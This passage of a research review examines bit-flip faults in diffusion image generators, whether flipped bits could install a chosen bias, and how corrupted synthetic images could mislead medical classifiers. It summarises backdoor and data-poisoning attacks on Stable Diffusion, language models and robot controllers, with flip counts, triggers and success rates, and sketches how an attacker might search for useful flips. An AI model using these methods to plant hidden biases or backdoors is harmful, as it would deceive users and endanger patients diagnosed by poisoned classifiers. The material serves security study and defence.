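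Whether errors shrink at all is also uncertain. Zhong and colleagues measured the bracket in a small image generator, found that its maximum stretching effect was above 1 at every step, and concluded that errors can grow exponentially. *On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models* (2023) proves under certain assumptions that the accumulated error never falls from one step to the next. Both results seem to contradict the self-repair that Wen and colleagues observed.

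The contradiction is weaker than it looks. The maximum stretching effect describes the direction in which errors grow fastest, but the error from a particular flip may lie mostly in directions in which errors shrink. The proof concerns the gap between whole distributions of pictures. It also assumes that the denoiser's output looks like standard random noise whatever its input, which may not be true of a badly damaged denoiser. The evidence for self-repair is also limited, as it comes from a few traces of single pixel values. Some errors probably shrink while others grow.

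The clearest evidence that lasting weight errors build up comes from the analog chips. Feng and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps for a generator of tiny pictures and kept the same errors in the weights throughout each run. These are the FID scores, where lower is better:

| Steps | Intact weights | Weights with lasting errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.68 | 29.37 |
| 50 | 7.18 | 16.28 |
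| 100 | 5.39 | 33.53 |
| 1,000 | 4.12 | 182.61 |

More steps always gave better pictures when the weights were intact, but with damaged weights they helped only up to about 50 steps and then made the pictures much worse, as one would expect if every step adds to the damage. Adding fresh randomness to the early steps improved the score for 100 steps from 33.53 to 5.90. The researchers think the randomness stops the errors from all pushing in the same direction, although they didn't measure the directions.

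These chips have small errors in all of their weights, which is a different kind of damage from one or two flipped bits in a single weight. Language models also give reason for caution. They reuse their weights for every word fragment, yet *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports that memory faults were only marginally more disruptive than computational ones. None of these studies flipped the same bit of the same weight for one step in one run and for all the steps in another, which would measure the effect of persistence in an image generator.

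## Can flipped bits install a chosen bias?

Searches of preprints and the web found no study of flipping selected bits in a text-to-image model, or in any other image diffusion model, to give its pictures a chosen bias, though one may exist.

Researchers have put chosen biases into Stable Diffusion by retraining it, and they have put chosen behaviour into classifiers, language models and robot controllers by flipping bits. It is still unknown whether a handful of flips can do to an image generator what retraining does. It looks possible but harder than in a classifier. The closest attempt, which tried to steer a diffusion-like robot controller towards a chosen movement, stalled.

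### Degraded output, accidental skew and chosen bias

*Invisible Hands* (2025), a paper on language models, calls a bit-flip attack untargeted if it broadly degrades the model and targeted if it induces a specific behaviour. These two categories are too coarse for image generators, because a damaged generator can favour some content that nobody chose.

Degraded output means worse pictures, such as static, blur or blocks of colour. One picture is usually enough to see it.

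Accidental skew means that a corrupted generator produces some content too often across many pictures, though nobody chose that content. The digit generator that collapsed to 1s and 9s is the only clear example in an image generator.

A bias is chosen if the attacker decides on it first and then finds bit flips that produce it. For example, an attacker might want every image of a doctor to show a man. Flips that put every doctor in a snowy street would also bias the images, but not in the way the attacker chose.

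Showing that a memory fault skews a model's output takes many pictures from the same damaged model. Coalson and colleagues saw a substantial difference, such as an extra tree, in 17% of the videos they inspected after a memory fault. But they generated only one video with each fault, so nobody knows whether the same fault would have added trees to other videos. It may have acted like a new draw of starting noise, which changes every picture but not the overall mix of content.

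An attacker with a copy of the model could flip bits one at a time, look at the pictures and keep a flip they like. They would be choosing a bias, but only from the effects that flips in that network happen to produce. Single flips could lock Chen and colleagues' clothing classifier onto trousers but not onto T-shirts, which suggests that some effects may be unavailable.

Testing flips one by one to find one that produces the desired bias is also slow in a large model. A machine that generates one picture per second and tests each flip with 100 pictures would take about 44,000 years to try every weight bit in Stable Diffusion's denoiser. An attacker would need a way to predict which flips are worth trying.

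### Biases installed by fine-tuning

In *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*, Naseh and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, to plant biases that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Researchers call such hidden, conditional behaviour a backdoor.

Their experiments covered more than 200,000 generated images and hundreds of fine-tuned models, and they estimated that an attack would cost $10 to $15. The model remained as useful as before when the trigger was absent. The biased images produced with the trigger still matched their prompts well, so anyone who didn't already know which bias to look for would have trouble finding it.

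So Stable Diffusion can have a chosen bias without any obvious loss of quality. If bit flips can't install one, the reason must be the limits of bit flips rather than a property of the model that prevents bias.

In *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026) went further by changing the main object in the picture. They retrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that a common misspelling, such as "ct" for "cat", produces a picture of a different animal, such as a dog, with a patterned patch added. Retraining the denoiser took four or five example pictures for each of nine categories.

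The attack did little damage to ordinary pictures. For 100 prompts about dogs, the average cosine similarity between picture and prompt fell from 0.313 to 0.308, so someone monitoring the generator with that score would see nothing wrong.

Other backdoors for image generators replace the whole picture, impose a style or change what the people and objects in a scene are doing. *BadBlocks* (2025) plants its backdoor by retraining only selected blocks of the network, and reports that some components are much easier to backdoor than others. But even a single block has a great many weights, and fine-tuning can adjust all of them together.

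#### Biases that spread beyond the trigger

Even with fine-tuning, it is difficult to confine a planted bias to prompts that contain its trigger. When Al Nahian and colleagues tried their attack on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has a transformer denoiser, the pattern at first also appeared in images generated from prompts without the trigger. They had to add a training objective that penalised changes to the model's normal output, and the attacked model's images were still occasionally grainy or had sharp edges.

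*When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) compares two ways of planting a backdoor through the text side of a generator. Retraining the text encoder's weights made pictures match their prompts less well, even for trigger-free prompts close in meaning to the planted content. Adjusting only the list of numbers that represents one placeholder word did far less harm to such prompts, apart from a few bad cases.

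The difference makes sense because the numbers for a single word are used only when that word is in the prompt, whereas the encoder's weights help encode every prompt. Nearly all the weights in a generator are shared in this way, so flipping a bit in one of them tends to affect prompts the attacker didn't have in mind. Fine-tuning can adjust other weights to cancel these side effects, but an attacker who flips only a few bits has much less room to do so.

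### Targeted flips in classifiers and language models

The number of bit flips needed to plant a backdoor in a classifier has dropped to one. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), two early attacks needed 84 and 12 flips in ResNet-20, a small network that sorts photographs into ten categories. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) then presented OneFlip, which needs one flip in a full-precision classifier, and *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) presented a one-flip attack on classifiers with compressed weights.

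In the slides for *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li reports near-perfect success with almost no loss of accuracy on normal pictures. This suggests that flipping a single bit can cause a model to produce a result the attacker chose, and to do so only when triggered.

OneFlip has two advantages that an attacker of an image generator would lack. One is the order of work. The method first finds a suitable weight and then designs a trigger to fit it. The trigger is a pattern in the input picture, which the attacker can adjust pixel by pixel until it has the desired effect. A written prompt offers no such freedom, because it consists of whole words and the user writes it. An attacker who wants to bias pictures of doctors has to work with the word "doctor" as it stands. (Some generators also accept reference pictures, and those could carry a fitted pattern.)

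The form of a classifier's output also makes it easier to backdoor. A classifier computes one score per category and picks the highest, so a backdoor only has to push one score above the rest. A generator has no score for "male" that an attacker could raise, because the attribute depends on thousands of latent values that have to fit together.

Language models are a closer comparison. *TFL* (2026) describes an attack, typically needing fewer than 50 bit flips, that makes a model give attacker-chosen false answers to particular prompts while still answering unrelated questions correctly. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends targeted flips to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several stages, and reports that its method beats existing ones.

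*TFL* describes an attack with every element of a chosen bias, since the attacker picks the prompts and the content, and other outputs are supposed to stay the same. The same attack on a text-to-image model would show that flipped bits can install a chosen bias there. But a language model writes by scoring the word fragments in a fixed vocabulary and choosing among them. To plant a false name in an answer, the flips have to raise the scores of a few fragments at the right moment, which is still rather like attacking a classifier.

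### Flips in robot controllers

Robot controllers called vision-language-action models are the nearest thing to a diffusion model that researchers have attacked with chosen bits. They take camera images and a written instruction, and output movements. Some of them use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, which starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps:

movement ≈ x₁ + Σ Δt · v_θ(x_t, t, c)

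Here x₁ is the random starting point, v_θ is the correction the network outputs at each step, c is the information it receives about the scene and the instruction, and Δt is the step size. The same formula would describe an image generator fairly well if the movement were a latent and c were an encoded prompt.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the team that corrupted Stable Diffusion) compared both sorts of controller, with weights stored as 8-bit integers. Controllers that output movements directly, or as a series of tokens, failed after one to five well-chosen flips. In one set of 50 simulated trials, three flips reduced the success rate from 88% to 0%, while 300 random flips left it at 80%. The flow-matching controllers took about 100 to 300 chosen flips to fail.

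This suggests that refining the output in steps gives some protection, perhaps because later steps correct part of the error. But the controllers also differ in size, design and training, which may account for some or all of the difference.

To find the bits, they calculated gradients from the finished movement back through all ten steps on a single GPU. Their model has about 3.3 billion weights, several times as many as Stable Diffusion's denoiser. An image generator often takes 50 steps instead of ten, but a similar search by an attacker now looks possible.

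The most relevant result for a chosen bias comes from a flow-matching robot controller, where bit flips could disrupt the robot's movement but could not steer it to a chosen one. Gao, Chen and colleagues searched for flips that would drive the controller towards one fixed, valid movement, but progress stalled. They got much further by pushing the movement away from normal in a consistent direction, which was enough to make the robot fail after about 100 flips.

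Bit flips might install a bias more easily than they force a fixed movement. The robot had to make the same movement whatever its camera saw, but many different pictures would satisfy "every doctor is male", because it leaves the pose, the room, the lighting and almost everything else free.

#### A backdoor with 68 flips

*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) installed a backdoor in robot controllers by flipping 68 bits. The robot works normally until a particular object, such as a red mug, comes into view, and then it fails its task. The attack succeeded 90.22% to 100% of the time across two controllers and four sets of simulated tasks. In scenes without the object, the robot's task success rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

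One of the two controllers, GR00T N1.7, generates its movements by flow matching. The flips were in the module that passes information about the scene and the instruction to the flow-matching generator, so the generator was intact but received a misleading description. The counterpart in a text-to-image model would be a flip in the text encoder, which is still untested.

The attack works because the model already represents the object, so the flips don't have to teach it what a mug looks like. Zhao and colleagues found that a handful of the numbers inside the controller were enough to tell whether the object was in view. Most of the flips make one internal value respond strongly to the object and barely respond otherwise, and a few more turn that response into a large disturbance. A text-to-image model must likewise represent doctors and gender somewhere, or it couldn't draw a male doctor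 on request.

The trigger was fairly specific to the red mug. The robot's success rate was 0% with that mug in view. It stayed above 92% with a green, blue or yellow mug but dropped to 65–83% with an orange one, depending on the angle. This resembles the spill-over in fine-tuned text encoders, where prompts close in meaning to the planted content were affected most.

In *FlipVLA*, the attacker decides when the robot fails but not what it does instead, so the attack falls short of installing a chosen bias. An equivalent attack on an image generator would degrade every picture of a doctor and leave other pictures unaffected.

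Zhao and colleagues found that 68 flips were enough for a flow-matching controller, while Gao, Chen and colleagues needed at least 100. But the two attacks targeted different parts of different models, and Zhao and colleagues flipped bits in bfloat16 weights instead of 8-bit integers. Neither result establishes how many flips an image generator would need.

### Few weights and fixed jumps

Fine-tuning changes a great many weights by small amounts. The denoiser training of Al Nahian and colleagues gives an idea of the scale. It ran for 600 steps with a learning rate, the setting that controls how far weights move per step, of 0.000005. With the training method they used, a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so the total change is at most around:

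600 × 0.000005 = 0.003

For a weight of 0.05, that is 6%. The bias comes from the combined effect of such changes across the network.

Bit flips change few weights, and each weight can take only a few new values. For example, flipping a fraction bit in a float16 weight of 0.05 changes it by between 0.00003 and 0.016. Flipping one of the other six bits can change the weight to about 3,277, as in the earlier example, but it can also produce smaller changes, such as to 0.0125, 0.1 or 0.8.

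Several of these jumps are as small as the changes from fine-tuning, but moving one weight out of 866 million by 0.003 will do almost nothing. The jump to 3,277 often ruins the picture. The attacker needs a jump between these sizes, big enough to change the picture but small enough to keep it clean.

Such jumps probably exist, since many of the visible changes in the hand-sorted videos came from faults that spared the highest exponent bit.

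Getting the content to change in the right direction is harder. Suppose that shifting an internal description from "a doctor" to "a male doctor" means changing 1,024 numbers by equal amounts. A flipped weight in the layer that produces them directly changes only one. If k flips change k of the numbers by the right amount, the cosine between the resulting change and the desired one is:

cosine = √(k / 1,024)

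A cosine of 1 would mean that the change perfectly matched the one the attacker wanted. One flip gives 0.03 and 50 flips give 0.22, so most of the change would be something else.

This calculation assumes the worst case for the attacker, with the attribute spread evenly over all the numbers. If gender were concentrated in 20 of them, 20 well-chosen flips could in principle match it. *FlipVLA* found that a few numbers reveal whether an object is present, which makes this more plausible, although being able to read an attribute from a few numbers doesn't mean an attacker can control it through them. Later layers also mix the numbers together, so a flip in an earlier layer can shift many of them at once, in a combination fixed by the intact weights.

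An attacker also has many flips to choose from. A single flip can move a weight to only a few other values, but the denoiser's 14 billion bits form about 10²⁰ different pairs, and a useful combination could well be among them. It is hard to find because gradients poorly predict the effects of large jumps and don't account for how flips interact.

Chosen effects are also hard to produce reliably. *ROBBIN* notes that hammering a real memory chip also flips bits the attacker didn't plan to flip, so the finished backdoor differs from its design, and its success rate and the model's accuracy become unpredictable. A few extra flips are a bigger problem for an attacker who wants clean pictures of male doctors than for one who only wants to ruin pictures.

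An attacker who has the model's weights and can flip some tens or hundreds of specific bits seems able to install a chosen bias, judging by the results on language models and robots. With one or two flips, the attacker would more likely be limited to whatever bias those flips can produce, if any. Both judgements are based on comparisons with other kinds of model, and a single good experiment on an image generator could overturn them.

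### An experiment on an image generator

In the most useful experiment, researchers would take a generator with public weights and write down several biases before searching for bits to flip. Each bias would have an opposite, such as male and female doctors, or red and blue umbrellas. If the search can find flips that produce whichever colour the researchers ask for, the bias is chosen, but if it can produce only red umbrellas, it has found a skew in the network. Simulated flips would be enough, since the experiment only concerns what a corrupted model draws.

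The researchers would then look for the best set of 1, 10, 50 and 200 flips for each bias, and compare the results with:

- the undamaged generator
- the same number of random flips
- a generator fine-tuned to have the same bias.

The random flips would also show how common accidental skew is, which nobody has measured in a text-to-image model.

Detecting a bias by counting the pictures that show the target attribute takes a moderate number of images. If the intact generator draws male doctors 70% of the time and the corrupted one 90%, comparing 60 pictures from each would detect the difference about 80% of the time. The larger danger is mistaking chance results for bias. A researcher who tests 1,000 harmless flips at the usual 5% threshold will find about 50 that appear to cause bias. The flips that look best therefore need a second test with new prompts and new starting noise.

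The pictures must also stay clean, and unrelated prompts must produce the same mix of content as before. Software can do most of the counting, but people should check a sample, because a program that labels gender or colour may label badly damaged pictures with high confidence.

If the search fails, the search itself may have been poor. To help check this, the researchers could again change only 50 weights, but let each one take any value instead of the few that a flip can reach. If this easier task works and the flips don't, the obstacle is the restriction to those few values. If a thorough search fails even with free values, changing 50 weights is probably too little to install that bias, by bit flips or any other means.

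## How could a corrupted generator damage models trained on its images?

A corrupted generator could pass on its faults if engineers use its images to train other models. Chen and colleagues' damaged digit generator drew almost nothing but 1s and 9s, and they expect a classifier trained on its images to answer "1" or "9" for any input. In their X-ray example, a classifier trained only on benign images from a corrupted generator would label most patients healthy.

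Both are predictions, since the paper doesn't report training a classifier on corrupted pictures, and nobody else seems to have trained one on the output of a bit-flipped generator. The X-ray prediction is also incomplete, because the same corrupted pictures could push a classifier towards false alarms instead, depending largely on how the pictures are labelled.

The digit prediction is most convincing for a classifier that learns only from the damaged generator, since it would never see the other eight digits. Suppose engineers instead mix 10,000 damaged pictures with 1,000 real examples of each digit. The 1s and 9s make up 12,000 of the 20,000 pictures, or 60% instead of the 20% in a balanced set. But the classifier has 1,000 real 3s to learn from, and a clear 3 looks nothing like a 1 or a 9. The imbalance would mostly affect sloppily written digits, such as a 7 that could pass for a 1.

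### Synthetic images in medical training sets

Data augmentation means adding generated or altered examples to a training set. Medical researchers use it mainly because scans of rare conditions are scarce. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), which illustrates the problem, classifiers trained on a small set of real trauma images ended up predicting the most common category.

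Training models on generated images is well established in research. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, a systematic review, covers 160 studies of synthetic medical images published between January 2020 and September 2025. GANs made the images in 119 of these studies, though diffusion models have become more common in recent years. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS*, a paper on European health data, states that synthetic images are increasingly used to train diagnostic tools.

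A training set can contain far more synthetic images than real ones. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on chest X-rays and the matching reports. They then generated 565,154 X-rays, more than eight times the number of real ones in their classifier's training set.

They measured the benefit with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased scan higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Mixing the synthetic X-rays with the real ones raised AUROC by 2.7% on average across five test sets. Training on the synthetic X-rays first and the real ones afterwards raised it by 6.5%.

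Other studies found results ranging from a large gain to no gain. *Enhancing Fetal Plane Classification Accuracy with Data Augmentation Using Diffusion Models* (2025) tested synthetic ultrasound images. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested chest X-rays. *Does DCGAN-Based Synthetic Augmentation Improve Brain Tumor MRI Classification?* (2026) used DCGANs, the type of generator that Chen and colleagues attacked.

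| Images | Real | Synthetic | Synthetic share | Effect of adding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chest X-rays (Moroianu and colleagues) | about 66,000 | 565,154 | 89% | AUROC up 2.7% on average |
| fetal ultrasound | 9,923 | 30,000 | 75% | accuracy up from 75.5% to 88.3% in one classifier and from 89.9% to 91.6% in another |
| chest X-rays (He and colleagues) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 80% | no consistent gain |
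| brain MRI | 5,600 | 2,000 | 26% | no consistent gain |

Synthetic images can be especially useful for rare categories. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) examines signs of medical conditions in people's faces. Extra synthetic images of rare categories raised accuracy, averaged across categories, from 64.0% to 69.4%. In *Synthetic Generation and Latent Projection Denoising of Rim Lesions in Multiple Sclerosis* (2025), just 100 synthetic examples of a rare brain lesion improved a classifier's accuracy and its ability to find the lesion.

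A corrupted generator could do the most damage in rare categories, because there are few real pictures to outweigh the bad ones.

### From the request to the finished classifier

Engineers first decide which images to request. Moroianu and colleagues built their prompts from the findings in real radiology reports and a patient's age, race and sex. A bit flip that spoils only images of pneumonia does no harm unless someone requests pneumonia. A DCGAN takes no prompt, so the brain MRI study trained a separate one for each of its four categories. A flip in one of those generators would spoil only that generator's category.

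A computational fault that spoils one picture hardly matters among half a million, but a memory fault lasts until someone reloads the model. Moroianu and colleagues generated their X-rays in 360 GPU-hours, or about 1,570 finished pictures per GPU-hour. At that rate, one GPU running with a corrupted weight for ten hours would produce about 15,700 pictures, less than 3% of the set. A project that needs only 1,800 pictures could make them all on one GPU in little more than an hour, so a single flip at the start could affect every picture.

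The labels for generated images often come from the request. Moroianu and colleagues took theirs from the text of the reports, and *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) paired each image with the condition used to generate it. If a corrupted generator produces a healthy chest in response to "pneumonia", the image gets the wrong label. A doctor or a trained classifier could label each image by its appearance instead, which would make the labels right but leave too many healthy scans in the training set.

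A filter stops only the damage it checks for. Moroianu and colleagues used trained classifiers to check whether each picture matched the requested sex, race and age. They retried failed prompts up to three times and discarded 58,558 of 623,712 prompts. This filter would probably reject static, but it would accept a clean picture of a healthy chest when the prompt asked for pneumonia, because it didn't check for disease.

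When choosing which version of the generator to use, the researchers had tested whether its images showed the requested diseases. Classifiers trained on real X-rays recognised the diseases in those images with an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.88 on real X-rays. The test would not have detected a bit flip that happened afterwards.

A filter for realism would have the same weakness, since an image of a healthy chest is realistic. *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) notes that most medical image generators optimise realism without explicit control over clinical findings.

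Mixing enough real images into the training data dilutes the damage. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) shows how much the proportion can matter even when the generator is intact. Adding 40,000 synthetic scan slices to 500 real ones made a classifier worse. When the same 40,000 were added to about 20,000 real slices, the classifier performed as well as one trained on all 58,499 real slices.

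Training a classifier on synthetic pictures first and real ones afterwards may also limit the damage, because the second stage could correct some of what the classifier learned from corrupted pictures. Moroianu and colleagues found that this order worked better for ordinary synthetic pictures, but nobody has tested whether it also protects against corrupted ones.

Engineers are most likely to notice the damage if they test the classifier on real scans that doctors have labelled. They should also compare its score with that of a classifier trained only on real data. If they instead test it on a held-out part of the mixed set of real and generated scans, the test will contain the same wrong labels, and a classifier that has learned the errors will score well.

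### A worked example with 2,000 real scans

Suppose a hospital has 1,900 healthy scans and 100 diseased ones. Its engineers use a generator to make 1,800 more diseased scans to balance the two groups, but a bit flip in the generator makes all 1,800 look healthy.

| Training set | Labels, healthy to diseased | Healthy-looking scans with the label "diseased" | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| real scans only | 19 to 1 | none | some missed disease |
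| intact generator | 1 to 1 | none | fewer missed cases |
| corrupted, labels follow the request | 1 to 1 | 1,800 of 3,700 (48.6%) | false alarms |
| corrupted, labels follow appearance | 37 to 1 | none | more missed disease |
| corrupted, filter rejects every mismatch | 19 to 1 | none | same as real scans only |

If each synthetic scan is labelled with the condition requested from the generator, a classifier that can't distinguish synthetic scans from real ones learns that nearly half of healthy-looking scans are diseased, and should give a healthy patient a disease probability of about 48.6%. With a cut-off of 50%, an ideal classifier would still narrowly classify that patient as healthy, but small errors would make it classify many healthy patients as diseased. A hospital that used a cut-off of 20% to avoid missing disease would flag everyone.

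AUROC might not reveal the problem. The 100 real diseased scans all have correct labels, so scans with clear signs of disease could still get probabilities near 100%. The classifier would then rank patients correctly even though it gave healthy ones high probabilities of disease. Engineers would see the fault by counting false alarms at the cut-off the hospital intends to use.

If the labels follow appearance, the effect is greatest for unclear scans. Take a scan with a faint shadow, of a kind that is 25 times as common among diseased scans as among healthy ones. A well-calibrated classifier would estimate:

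odds of disease = 25 × (number of diseased scans / number of healthy scans)

For a classifier trained only on real scans, the odds of disease are 25 × 100/1,900, or about 1.3, which is a probability of 57%. Adding the corrupted scans lowers the odds to 25 × 100/3,700, or about 0.68, which is a probability of 40%. At a cut-off of 50%, the first classifier flags the patient and the second misses the disease. The planned training set, with equal numbers, would have given a probability of 96%.

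Engineers can correct for an imbalance by giving rare examples more weight during training. This could cancel much of the effect of a 37-to-1 ratio, but it can't correct wrong labels.

A filter that checks for disease would reject all 1,800 scans. The classifier wouldn't improve as the hospital had hoped, but it would be no worse than one trained on real scans alone. The engineers would also have good reason to suspect the generator, since it had failed every request.

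Chen and colleagues predicted that a corrupted X-ray generator would make a classifier favour "benign". This fits the case in which images are labelled by how they look, which is a natural assumption for their digit generator because it takes no request. But in the two chest X-ray projects that took their labels from the request, the same corruption would push the classifier towards false alarms.

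### If the classifier learns to recognise synthetic scans

The calculations above assume that synthetic scans look just like real ones, but synthetic scans often carry slight traces of the generator. A classifier may detect these traces even if people can't.

This could protect real patients. If each generated image is labeled with what was requested, the classifier could learn to call a scan diseased when it shows either signs of disease or traces of the generator. Real scans have no such traces, so the 1,800 wrong labels would have little effect on how the classifier reads them. It would do about as well on real scans as a classifier trained only on the 2,000 real ones.

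Synthetic images can also mislead a model when they are concentrated in one class. In *Synthetic Simplicity*, Raja Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish two-chamber from four-chamber ultrasound views of the heart, using 400 images of each. In the most extreme version, every two-chamber image was real and every four-chamber image was synthetic. The network learned to tell real from synthetic instead of distinguishing the views, and its accuracy on real four-chamber images was close to zero. They found a similar effect with handwritten 2s and 4s, although accuracy fell more gradually.

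The hospital's training set comes close to that extreme, because all its healthy scans are real and 1,800 of the 1,900 scans labeled diseased are synthetic. A classifier that marked every synthetic scan diseased and every real scan healthy would match the labels on 3,700 of the 3,800 training scans, or 97.4%. In the clinic, where every scan is real, it would miss every case of disease. Wrong labels could lead to missed disease as well as false alarms.

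A classifier could learn the same shortcut from an intact generator's images, but those images would also show signs of disease that it could use. In the corrupted scans, traces of the generator are the only features that predict the 1,800 wrong labels.

*Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) similarly warns that classifiers can learn signals specific to a picture's source instead of tumour features, especially when a large share of the pictures is synthetic. One remedy is to use synthetic pictures in every category. Raja Babu and colleagues found that accuracy held up when the images of each ultrasound view were about half real and half synthetic. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024), a study of gender bias in image models, found that traces of the generator did less harm when they were spread evenly across groups.

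### Evidence from backdoored generators

The strongest evidence that a compromised generator can harm a classifier comes from backdoors. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models to add a hidden pattern to every picture of one category, such as golf balls. The pictures still showed golf balls and were correctly labelled. A classifier trained on them could learn to associate the pattern with the label "golf ball", so an attacker could later add the pattern to a picture of something else and make the classifier label it a golf ball.

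In one test, the researchers trained a generator from scratch on small pictures in ten categories, then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and synthetic pictures. The attack's pattern appeared in 5% of the training set. With a pattern of light and dark waves, the attack succeeded 99.61% of the time, compared with 96.80% for poisoning the real training pictures directly. Four other patterns had success rates between 63% and 80%.

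Ordinary testing wouldn't have exposed the attack. With the wave pattern, the classifier's accuracy on normal pictures was 94.20%, slightly better than the 93.8% it reached with no synthetic pictures. The generator's FID also barely changed, from 9.03 to 9.47.

When only half of the chosen category's pictures in the generator's training set carried the pattern, the success rate fell from 99.61% to 76.30% for the wave pattern and from 72.19% to 14.13% for another.

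The attack was harder to carry out by fine-tuning an existing generator than by training one from scratch. With one of the subtler patterns, simply fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 2.5%. Generators of this type lose fine detail when they compress pictures, and the denoiser tends to remove faint patterns as noise. With a pattern designed to survive compression and denoising, and a special training objective, the rate rose to 46.5%. The wave pattern reached 63.7%. These tests used slightly stronger patterns when attacking the classifier than when training the generator.

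The second half of this attack should also apply to bit flips, because a classifier learns from the images it receives, whether retraining or a flipped bit changed the generator. If a flip added a consistent pattern to one category's images, the classifier could learn to rely on that pattern.

The first half is much less certain, because Lu and colleagues added the pattern by adjusting large numbers of weights. If a flip added the same pattern to all ten categories, the classifier couldn't use it to tell them apart. A flip could more easily mark just one category if each had its own generator, like the DCGANs in the brain MRI study. Even then, an attacker would have to know the pattern to use it, and after a random fault there might be no attacker.

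### Evidence about missing content and bias

The digit and X-ray predictions are about missing content. The best comparison is work by He and colleagues, who trained a series of X-ray generators, each on images made by the previous one. By the fourth generation, the share of male patients had risen from 53% to 70%, and patients' ages had clustered more around middle age. Pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) had become much less common, while some common conditions had stayed about as frequent.

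A corrupted generator might cause changes like these. But the researchers only predict that a classifier trained on the fourth generation would do worse for women and for younger and older patients.

Researchers trained one set of classifiers on 5,000 real X-rays and another on 5,000 synthetic ones, then tested both on the same 500 real X-rays. With synthetic training, AUROC was 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for both pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and fractures. The figures for rarer findings are probably imprecise because the test set was small, but the results still suggest that details missing from a generator's images can weaken a classifier.

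However, missing details don't always have much effect. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) trained classifiers to find blood clots in the lungs. Their AUROC was 0.872 when trained on real scans, 0.862 on synthetic scans and 0.865 on a mixture.

Very unrealistic pictures may do less harm than Chen and colleagues expect. They predict that a classifier would get much worse if the digits in its training set were hard to recognise. In the brain MRI study, the synthetic scans had FID scores between 209 and 314, which indicates a large difference from real scans. Yet the reported effect, a shift in errors between categories, was much milder than the predicted one. However, only about a quarter of the study's training set was synthetic, and its scans may have been easier to recognise than the ruined digits.

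Research on inherited bias is also mixed. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), a classifier used a diffusion model's images to identify which collection of photographs the model was trained on. It was right 77.6% of the time, close to the reference accuracy of 82.0%, so generated images can preserve even subtle features of the training data. But *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) found that training classifiers on generated images didn't consistently increase or decrease their bias. The effect depended on factors including the data, the type of classifier and the quality of the generator.

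Studies of language models have found mixed evidence on whether hidden faults spread from one model to another trained on its output. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), a biased model generated harmless-looking text, and fine-tuning on that text increased social bias in all three model families tested. But *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that when models were poisoned by ordinary methods, less than 0.1% of the training text they generated contained the poison, because the attacker couldn't control what the next developer asked the model to generate.

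That obstacle would protect against a bit flip that affects only unusual prompts, but would help little when engineers ask for the category that the flip has spoiled, as in the hospital example. Lu and colleagues avoided the obstacle by tying their pattern to an ordinary category name. A flip in a denoiser weight could avoid it too, because the model uses that weight to generate every image.

### Why the harm outlasts the flip

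Reloading a generator from an intact file restores its weights but doesn't change the images it has already made. If the hospital reloads its generator the next morning, the 1,800 wrong scans will still be in the training set. Deleting them won't fix a classifier that has already learned from them, because their effect remains in the classifier's weights.

Repairing the classifier can be difficult even when engineers suspect a problem. Lu and colleagues tried a common defence against backdoors, removing the neurons that responded least to normal pictures, but found no setting that removed the backdoor and kept the classifier accurate. A shift towards "diseased" might be easier to correct than a backdoor, for instance by training the classifier further on real scans, but this would need testing.

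The dependable remedy is to remove the bad pictures and retrain the classifier from a version that wasn't trained on them. Engineers must first identify those pictures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that synthetic training sets for language models are usually too large to check completely, and half a million X-rays would be similarly hard to check. Records of which copy of the generator made each picture, and when, would narrow the search. If the engineers had also saved the prompts and the starting noise, they could regenerate the pictures with an intact generator and look for differences. Without such records, they might have to discard everything made since the generator was last known to be working correctly.

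Moroianu et al. released their synthetic X-rays for others to use. If a released set contained corrupted images, correcting the original wouldn't correct the copies other groups had downloaded or the classifiers they had trained. He et al. describe a similar problem in medical records, where a computer-written report that misses a collapsed lung can stay in a patient's file and later become training data.

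A second generator trained on the corrupted pictures could also learn to produce similar ones. A check for flipped bits would find nothing wrong with this generator or with a classifier trained on the pictures, because each model's weights would exactly match its saved file.

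## Could this happen to a deployed generator, and what would protect it?

Someone could probably corrupt a deployed image generator by flipping bits in its memory, but only on certain hardware with weak protection. There seems to be no public record of anyone doing this to a production system. Researchers have flipped bits in the weights of image classifiers on a real graphics card, and the same physical effect should work on a generator's weights. Ruining the images would be much easier than biasing them in a chosen way.

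### What an attacker needs

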